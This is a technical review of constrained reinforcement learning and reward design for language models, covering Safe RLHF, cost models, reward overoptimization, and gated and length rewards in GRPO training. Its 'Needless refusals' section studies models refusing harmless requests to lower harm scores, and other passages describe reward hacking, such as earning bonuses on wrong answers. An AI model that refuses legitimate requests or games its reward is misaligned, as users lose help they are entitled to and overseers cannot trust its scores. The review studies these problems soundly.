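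One remedy is to give the policy a small bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. If the weight on entropy is 0.1 and the price is about 1.085, the policy has a single optimum, which gives A a probability of 30%. In larger problems the bonus shifts the solution slightly, so high accuracy requires a small weight. Müller and colleagues combine such a bonus with a term that keeps the prices small, and their proof covers any number of constraints.

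Lu and colleagues drop the assumption, needed in many earlier proofs, that an episode may start in any state. For their fastest method that updates the policy once per price update, the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. In the 2024 guarantee from Müller and colleagues, the number grows as 1/ε^10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. These are upper bounds, and real training may be much faster.

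The same four researchers use a squared penalty instead of an entropy bonus in an earlier paper, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. With this penalty, the objective in the example at λ = 1 becomes

0.3 − 5(x − 0.3)²

which has its only maximum at x = 0.3. No ordinary reward for single steps could produce this objective, because it squares an average over episodes. The proof covers tables and a simple class of policies with fixed features. With neural networks, the method performed about as well as CPO and an established Lagrangian version of PPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the guarantee no longer applied.

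A designer who uses a policy based on a large neural network therefore still has to measure the cost of the exact version to be deployed. Those measurements should use new episodes, because choosing the version with the lowest cost in noisy training data favours versions that were just lucky.

### Violations during training and after it

A last-iterate guarantee does not prevent a robot that learns in a real warehouse from causing damage long before training ends. In a simulator, a crash during training does no harm if the finished policy is safe.

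Many proofs about learning in the real environment add up violations so that an episode far below the limit cancels one above it, even though it does not undo the damage. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this problem "error cancellations". In the two-action example, the total violation over a full cycle is zero by this measure, although the excess cost is 0.08. Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm could be unsafe in every second episode and still have a perfect score.

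They therefore add up only the amounts over the limit and ignore any amounts under it. For problems small enough for tables, their algorithm was the first of its kind proven to keep this total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The average excess per episode thus shrinks towards zero, but the learner may still break the limit many times, especially early on.

Avoiding violations from the first episode onward requires prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) starts with a policy that the designer already knows is safe. The learner repeats this policy until its estimates are accurate enough to show that similar policies are also safe, and only then starts looking for more reward.

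A limit on expected cost also allows individual episodes to go badly, both during training and afterwards. *Saute RL* measured this while training a simulated car to reach goals:

| Method | Average task score | Average cost | Cost at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary price | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| PID-controlled price | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
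| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

PID control had a lower average cost than the ordinary price but a higher cost in its worst episodes. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, nearly eliminated the cost and lost little of the task score. Its objective is to keep the cost of almost every episode within the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average.

### A separate price for every state

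A single limit can also hide differences between situations. A car might meet its limit on average while being needlessly careful on empty roads and dangerous at crossings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that apply separately to every state. Each state needs its own price, and a neural network has to estimate these prices because a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values.

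This network makes oscillation worse. A single price already lags behind changes in the policy, and the network also spreads each error to other states. Suppose the price in a state is w × φ, where w is a learned parameter and φ is 1 beside an obstacle and 0.8 a little farther away. A violation beside the obstacle that raises w by 0.5 also raises the price farther away by 0.4, even if the robot is safe there. The robot may then avoid the whole area. Its training data would then contain fewer examples from that area, and the network can stop assigning a high price beside the obstacle.

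Zhang and colleagues combine two remedies in their method, ALaM. The first is a squared penalty on violations, which responds before the prices have caught up. The second changes how the price network learns. The usual method adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises prices where violations occur, but the resulting change in each price can differ greatly from the intended one. ALaM first calculates a target price for each sampled state:

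target = max(0, current price + ρ × violation)

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. It then trains the network to match these targets, as in supervised learning. The price network updates only once every 200 policy steps, which gives the policy time to adapt.

The strictest version of the constraint allows no expected future cost. Since that cost is never negative, the target could then never fall below the current price. In the experiments, the researchers allowed a small cost of 0.1 to prevent excessive caution. This allowance also lets prices fall again.

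The ALaM experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, and used the same basic learning algorithm for all the price-based methods. Both the single price and the older price network oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillation, but often reduced the return too. ALaM had the best combined result for return and cost. The oscillations grew again when the squared penalty was kept but the price network was trained in the usual way, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

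The learned prices also made physical sense. As a robot moved faster, the price rose around an obstacle, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, because the robot would leave it sooner. The older network instead assigned a high price almost everywhere at high speed.

ALaM's convergence proof depends on three strong assumptions: that the networks can represent the correct prices exactly, that the return is a concave function of the policy, and that the expected future cost is a convex one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual way to obtain such convexity, which is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state, is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints. The evidence that their method is stable with real neural networks therefore comes mainly from the eight simulated tasks.

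## Limiting harm while training a language model to be helpful

An adjustable penalty can also limit the harm a language model does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a single reward model on people's comparisons of answers, so those people have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trained a model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm.

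### Two kinds of judgement

They started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model wrote three to six answers to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or harmful. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations.
3. They also compared the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
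4. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harm comparisons and safety labels.
5. They used PPO to train the language model for high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% of the time when they had to give one overall preference.

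Comparisons show only which of two answers is more harmful, so they cannot tell the cost model where harm begins. The safety labels fix this point at zero by adding a term to the cost model's loss:

−log σ(s × C)

Here C is the answer's cost, s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

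Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A moving average of the cost determined whether the multiplier rose or fell.

### Less harm and more help

Before the second and third rounds, the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to the crowdworkers. People and GPT-4 also compared answers from the different models, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as in chess. The gains from the original model to the final one, with the win rates they imply on the usual Elo scale, were:

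| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

These figures measure the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels in each round, so they can't be attributed to the constraint alone. Comparing the adjustable weight on the cost with fixed weights isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Training with values of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and training with values of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. GPT-4 judged that even the models trained with the intermediate values, 1 and 2, improved less than the model trained with the adjustable weight.

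In theory, a well-chosen fixed price should do just as well here. Fixed prices failed in the two-action example because every policy tied at the right price, but RLHF's KL penalty breaks such ties. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that each price λ then has a single best policy. It gives an answer a probability proportional to

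π_ref × e^((R − λC)/β)

where π_ref is the answer's probability under the original model, R its reward, C its cost and β the strength of the KL penalty. As the price rises, the average cost of this policy falls or stays the same. The advantage of the adjustable price in Dai and colleagues' test may therefore come from finding a better value than the seven they tried, or from how the price changed along the way.

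Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues use this result to avoid retraining the language model. Their method, LARA, uses binary search on a small set of calibration prompts to find λ, the weight on C. The unchanged model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and LARA picks the one with the highest R − λC. Its results came close to those of methods that retrain the model, but λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

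### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

Constraints can also stop training from over-optimising a reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied how optimising a reward model too strongly can make answers worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In a small numerical example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation against an imperfect reward gets stronger.

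In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the turning point the "proxy point" and use constraints to hold each reward there. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and variety.

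They found the proxy points in three steps:

1. Train the model to maximise one reward alone, without a KL penalty, and measure quality along the way.
2. Note the reward at which quality peaks, and do the same for the other reward.
3. Fit a surface to the results that predicts quality from both rewards together, and take its highest point.

The last step matters because the two rewards are correlated. Their joint peak was in a different place from their separate peaks, and targeting it gave better results.

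The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to match its proxy point. Its multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it rose too high. This version scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers allowed ten preliminary runs to choose those weights, the same number as for finding the proxy points. Its performance also held up better when they trained three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards but capped each at its proxy point did worse, probably because the conflict between maximising and capping made training unstable.

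The targets had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, training put too little weight on staying close to the original model and pushed the rewards past the useful range, which also reduced quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run to save computation. The algorithm tried several pairs of targets, measured the resulting quality and moved towards the better pairs. The search worked well, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the initial guesses may already have included a good one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the constrained method to a reward model that is itself a language model.

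All versions need some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice may mean pausing training to ask people. A simpler way to use the same information is to stop training when quality starts to fall, one of the remedies in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). But when there are several rewards, one may become misleading while another is still useful.

With some reward models, no amount of training improves true quality. In another case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the reward greatly overrates an answer that the language model already gives often, and true quality falls from the start of training. The best target would then be the reward that the language model earns before training.

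### What an average limit permits

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average over all prompts, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose 80 answers have a cost of −4 and 20 have a cost of 4. The average is −2.4, which meets the first round's limit of 0 even though a fifth of the answers are harmful. Even a limit of −3 permits 5 answers with a cost of 16 if the other 95 have a cost of −4. Adding harmless prompts to the training set also lowers the average without making any answer to a dangerous prompt safer.

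The average is also only an estimate from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It first trains the model under a stricter limit, which adds a safety margin to the estimated average. It then measures the cost of answers to prompts kept out of training and computes an upper bound:

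average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test answers and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above zero, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep using the original one.

Suppose the test answers have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the designer wants 95% confidence. The bound is about 0.004 with 1,000 answers, so the model fails, but about −0.026 with 2,000, so it passes. HC-RLHF keeps the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit at or below a chosen value, here 5%. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

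The guarantee still applies to the average cost, and it assumes that the cost model is right and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The formula for the bound also treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation if severe harm is so rare that the test set contains few or no examples of it.

RAD, a method from 2026 that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues describe briefly, constrains the whole distribution of harm across a model's answers. In the simplest constraint of this kind, the trained model may not exceed any given level of harm more often than a reference does. If 1% of the reference's answers are severely harmful, at most 1% of the trained model's answers may be. Very safe answers can therefore no longer make up for additional severely harmful ones. But the model could still concentrate its severely harmful answers on one type of prompt, such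 as questions about self-harm.

A limit on each answer would prevent this, but training would then depend on the worst answer the model could give. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, expect this to make training brittle, and they keep the average limit too.

Harm can also build up over a conversation even when each answer looks acceptable. Safe RLHF treats every answer separately. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the limit to the total harm over a continuing conversation, with later harm discounted. Its two algorithms learn from human preferences without first fitting a reward model, and both have convergence proofs.

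### A guarantee for the final model

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that in RLHF, too, the usual multiplier updates provide guarantees only for the average policy, despite the KL penalty. Their "optimistic" method uses the latest information to predict the next policy and multiplier, then goes back to the starting point and uses these predictions to make the actual update. The multiplier therefore responds to the predicted policy, which damps the oscillation.

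Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the best policy the limits allow if the algorithm can set the probability of every answer directly. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that the original model gives every answer a probability above zero. With a neural network, they guarantee only that the final policy comes near the best one, within a distance that depends on errors in the estimates and on which policies the network can represent.

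### Cost models that react to keywords

A constraint can't reliably limit harm if its measure of harm is inaccurate. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model often reacts to sensitive words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer only says that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless answer unsafe.

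Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the comparisons. Even if two answers are both safe, comparing them raises the cost of the slightly less safe one. Six answers to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They give an example in which a safe answer ends up with a positive cost with only five answers.

Their remedy, CS-RLHF, trains a cost model on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons between answers. To test it, they had Safe RLHF's language model answer 1,000 prompts. The new cost model marked 786 of the answers as safe, and people agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's own cost model marked only 94 as safe, and people agreed on 86, so it marked as harmful at least 628 answers that people considered safe. Dai and colleagues had reported that Safe RLHF's cost models classified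 85% to 96% of answers correctly on data collected like their training data. The much lower accuracy in this test suggests that Safe RLHF's cost model transfers poorly to new kinds of prompt.

CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable price with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The model maximises

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

In the two-action example, with λ = 2, the objective becomes p − 2 max(0, p − 0.3), where p is the probability of the harmful action A. It rises until p reaches 0.3 and then falls, so the best permitted policy is the only optimum. A fixed penalty on all harm cannot do this because it also applies within the limit.

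Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps any excess over the limit small. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, breaking the limit can add at most R_max to the average reward. A policy that exceeds the limit by v incurs a penalty of λv, so at the optimum v is at most R_max/λ. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the bound doubles.) The bound applies to the exact optimum, which training may not find. The researchers chose a moderate λ by trying several values, so the method still needs tuning. Near the limit, noise in the estimated average cost can switch the whole penalty on or off from one batch to the next.

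People compared the answers of CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into harmful answers:

| Question | CS-RLHF better | Safe RLHF better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is less harmful? | 677 | 455 | 40 |
| Which is more helpful? | 602 | 503 | 67 |

The lead in safety was much smaller, 554 to 509, against SACPO, which trains for the two objectives in separate steps. On 120 prompts designed to trick the models, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers counted as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. This result is weaker evidence because the cost model used to train CS-RLHF also judged the answers. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the new cost model from that of the new penalty.

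### Needless refusals

A model can lower its harm score by refusing to answer, even when the request is harmless. If the limit applies to the average score, such a refusal can make room for a harmful answer elsewhere. Only the reward for helpfulness discourages these refusals. Safe RLHF has some protection because the multiplier falls once the model is within the limit, which weakens the pressure to become safer. But that pressure lasts longer when the limit is stricter.

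An example from Dai and colleagues shows how a refusal can count as progress. When they asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, the model from the second round listed some and the final model refused. They classed the earlier answer as a successful attack. A student preparing for a debate might disagree, since someone can explain an argument without endorsing it. The share of harmful answers cannot be used to detect unnecessary refusals, because it falls whether or not a refusal was needed. The gain in helpfulness is some evidence that the model did not become too quick to refuse, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary requests, because many of the evaluation prompts were about harmful topics.

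A cost model that reacts to keywords makes needless refusals more likely, because it penalises good answers to innocent questions. Pandit and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Human judges found that Safe RLHF's model rightly answered 221 prompts and rightly refused 179, while CS-RLHF's model rightly answered 225 and rightly refused 191. CS-RLHF therefore improved refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced needless refusals.

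The labels in CS-RLHF may explain some of this. The researchers labeled any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and left intent for later work. The model may therefore refuse a legitimate request from a novelist or a security researcher.

### Scale and use by developers

The language models trained in these experiments range in size from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models may be better at identifying a user's purpose, but also at finding answers that a cost model wrongly rates as safe.

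Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that some earlier work combined two reward models by rules of thumb instead of setting an explicit limit on harm. Their examples come from DeepMind in 2022, Meta in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024. None of the studies discussed here reports that a leading developer used such a limit to train a released model in 2025 or 2026. Whether any did is unknown, because developers do not publish their full training methods.

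## Reward weights and gated rewards in training language models to reason

Language models that reason step by step often write far more than a question requires. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models such as DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, when a model that answers directly needs about 10. Developers want answers that are correct first and brief second, so they commonly add a reward for brevity to the reward for correctness and train with GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, found that combining the rewards this way loses information about the answers, and that moderate changes to the rewards' weights barely affect which objective the model favours.

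### How a sum of rewards loses information

In GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With several objectives, rᵢ is usually the sum of the separate rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being brief. GRPO then gives the same advantages to groups that differ a great deal:

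| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

An answer that succeeds on both objectives gets no more credit than one that succeeds on only one. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, avoids this by applying the formula to each reward separately, multiplying the results by any weights, and adding them. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow as the designer adds rewards. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge.

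GDPO does not distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. Every answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards also cancel exactly, because every answer earns one reward and misses the other. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, which is true for each reward alone but not for their equally weighted sum.

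A simpler repair would be to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. The averages over five runs were:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
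|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The version that did not divide by the standard deviation never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When the responses in a group differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the otherwise small format signal.

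### Why a lower weight barely mattered

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 answers per question. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With GDPO, correctness recovered and kept rising, but with GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply longer again.

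The researchers then tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight on brevity. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. Before this training, 55.4% of the model's answers were correct and 85.6% were over the length limit.

| Weight on brevity | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
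| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight on brevity hardly increased the share of over-long answers, which clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Even then, accuracy stayed below its level before training. Liu and colleagues explain that brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness, so the model learns it first unless its weight is very small.

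The formulas suggest another reason. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because some answers are shorter. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the brevity weight, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

Under GDPO the weight still affects the advantage, but normalising each reward separately magnifies rare failures. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one that is too long. Its advantage is +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, which total −2.78 if both rewards have a weight of 1. Each wrong but short answer gets −0.72, so training discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly. Its total becomes positive only when the weight on brevity falls below 0.26. The threshold differs between groups, but in this one a brevity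 weight of 0.5 would still discourage the correct answer.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A gated reward changes the incentive more directly. Liu and colleagues kept the reward for correctness but paid the one for brevity only if the answer was also correct. A wrong answer then earns 0, a correct but long one 1, and a correct and short one 2. The model no longer gains anything by being briefly wrong, and the early drop in correctness nearly disappeared. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model now scored:

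| Weight on brevity | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At full weight, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4.6-point gain amounts to between one and two problems. The gate also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%, compared with 68.0% before training.

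GRPO gained less from the gate at full weight but more at lower weights. At a weight of 0.5, it matched GDPO's full-weight average of 70.4%, but 17.1% of its answers were too long, compared with 4.9% for GDPO. With the gate, lowering the weight had a more predictable effect, because each reduction let more answers exceed the limit.

Liu and colleagues write that a gate forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. This holds for a single answer, since any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. It does not hold for the whole policy, whose average reward, with a weight w on brevity, is

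accuracy × (1 + w × share of correct answers that are short)

With w = 1, a model that is right 60% of the time and always brief earns an average reward of 1.2, while one that is right 80% of the time and never brief earns 0.8. A gate is therefore weaker than a strict ranking of objectives, and the weight determines how much accuracy the model may give up for brevity. Each correct answer earns between 1 and 1 + w, so the policy with the highest average reward keeps at least 1 / (1 + w) of the best attainable accuracy, which is half when w = 1 and 80% when w = 0.25.

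A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent whose secondary rewards covered its use of sources, its costs and its redundant steps. Adding them to the main reward let the agent earn them on wrong answers. The version that worked was

R = F + F × σ(F) × (sum of the secondary rewards)

Here F measures how well the answer matches the reference, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Safe RLHF's cost model. If F runs from 0 to 1, the secondary rewards are multiplied by 0 at F = 0, by 0.31 at F = 0.5 and by 0.73 at F = 1.

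Gating suits bonuses better than penalties. If the agent is penalized for wasted searches only when its answer is right, it can waste any number of searches on questions it gets wrong without penalty. Gating a penalty for harm in this way would leave harm in wrong answers unpunished. Gating also works only as well as the check that decides whether the reward or penalty applies, and whether training teaches a model to pursue the objective or to pass the check is a separate question.

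### When no answer earns the first reward

A gated reward gives almost no signal while the model rarely meets the first objective, because the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer earns 0. The ungated brevity reward would still give a signal, but it would only teach the model to write shorter wrong answers.

One remedy is to reward progress towards the first objective. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) trains a model to gather evidence by walking through a graph of connected items, a task in which most early attempts fail. Its rewards form a ladder:

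| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with valid formatting | 1.0 |
| Correct, with invalid formatting | 0.6 |
| Wrong, but valid formatting and new evidence found | 0.3 |
| Wrong, with valid formatting only | 0.2 |
| Wrong, with invalid formatting but a complete answer | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The paper's designers care only about the order of the rewards and chose the numbers to reproduce it, but GRPO uses the numbers themselves. In a group with no correct answers, a response that finds evidence gets as large an advantage as a correct answer would get in another group. The reward scheme therefore works best if the lower-ranked behaviors really do lead to the higher-ranked ones.

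*CADENCE* (2026) gives partial credit for wrong numerical answers that come close. The credit is 1 / (1 + relative error), so an answer of 90 receives 0.91 when the true value is 100. An earlier draft of the method rewarded only correct answers, so a solution with the right set-up and a slip in the last calculation received nothing. Partial credit raised the share of answers with a reward from about 49% to about 55%. But it does not distinguish a slip from a lucky guess, and in many problems a number near the right one does not indicate good reasoning.

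### Length penalties that make training collapse

The reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments depends only on whether an answer is under the length limit. Many other methods add a length term that changes with every token. *DLER* (2025), whose training set-up Liu and colleagues follow, describes both kinds of reward.

A continuous length penalty can make GRPO discourage correct answers, even if the penalty applies only to them. In an example from Li and colleagues, three of six answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. The penalty lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong answers get 0. The longest correct answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but that reward is below the group's average of 0.255, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) identifies the same problem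 with any fixed weight on brevity, and proposes adjusting the reward to how hard the question is for the current model.

The remedy in *DRPO* is to compare correct answers only with each other. Each one gets a weight proportional to

e^((1 − length / maximum length) / λ)

where λ sets how much brevity matters. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the three correct answers have weights of 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15 relative to their average. Training pushes hardest towards the shortest, but it still encourages the longest. On simple school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its length by 77% for a 1.1% loss in performance. The next best method lost 4.3% for a 68% cut.

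A related problem explains the collapses in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, where a weight of only 0.01 on the length of wrong answers ruined training. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight. A difference of ten tokens can then produce advantages as large as those produced by the difference between right and wrong answers. According to the paper's proof, these advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge. The formula actually caps them, at 3.75 for a group of 16, but they don't shrink as the differences in length get smaller.

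Two details make this explanation less certain. It assumes that the reward penalises long wrong answers, but the printed formula for the runs with weights of 0.01 to 0.10 penalises short wrong answers more. GRPO-LEAD, one of the methods that collapsed, has a listed reward of −1 for every wrong answer regardless of length, yet its accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 88.8% to 55.8%. The clearest case is a plain penalty on the length of all answers: accuracy fell from 86.8% to 68.0%, and the average answer shrank to 561 tokens. These runs are better evidence that continuous length rewards are dangerous than that wrong answers are the cause.

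The same paper argues that a simple length limit is safer, because an answer under the limit earns no extra reward for being shorter. This fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which answers did not shrink to almost nothing even though short wrong answers also earned the ungated reward. But the limit did not prevent GRPO's decline after 400 steps.

For designers who want steady pressure to be brief, the paper proposes ACOER, which pays a bonus for short correct answers only. Two adjustments are meant to stop the model from compressing these too far:

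- ACOER measures brevity against 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens, instead of against a fixed maximum.
- The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time. If accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% at a time.

The second adjustment resembles a penalty with an adjustable weight, applied to lost accuracy. After 1,200 steps, the model trained with ACOER scored 88.4% on the 500 problems, against 88.8% before training, and used 62% fewer tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. With a fixed bonus for short correct answers, one run ended at 84.4% and the other collapsed to 59.6%. The paper reports only one ACOER run, on one model with 1.7 billion parameters, so ACOER may have avoided collapse partly by luck.

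### Changing the weights during training

Other methods from 2026 adjust the weights as the model improves. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) object in *SAW* that GDPO gives a reward the same influence after the model has mastered it. The remaining differences in that reward are then mostly noise, but normalising each reward separately enlarges them to the size of real differences. *SAW* weights each reward by its coefficient of variation over the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This is 1 for a reward that answers earn half the time and 0.1 for one they earn 99% of the time.

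Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead adjust each objective's weight according to its room for improvement. They multiply the designer's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of its possible range that the objective's average reward has reached. With γ = 0, this is ordinary GDPO, and a larger γ shifts more of the training to objectives the model has not yet mastered.

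*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward weights and changes only the divisor GRPO uses to compute advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards, which depends mostly on the rewards with the largest scale. In one of the paper's examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, which does not depend on their scale. This multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number, so it changes how much each group counts but not which answers in the group training favours.

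The methods assign different advantages to the answers in the earlier group, where 8 of 16 answers are correct and one of the correct answers is too long. The table shows the advantages from each formula before any batch-wide rescaling. These values assume that the whole batch looks like this group and, for the two methods with changing weights, that the weight on correctness is 1.

| Method | Correct and short | Correct but too long | Wrong but short |
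|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.10 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| GDPO | 1.22 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
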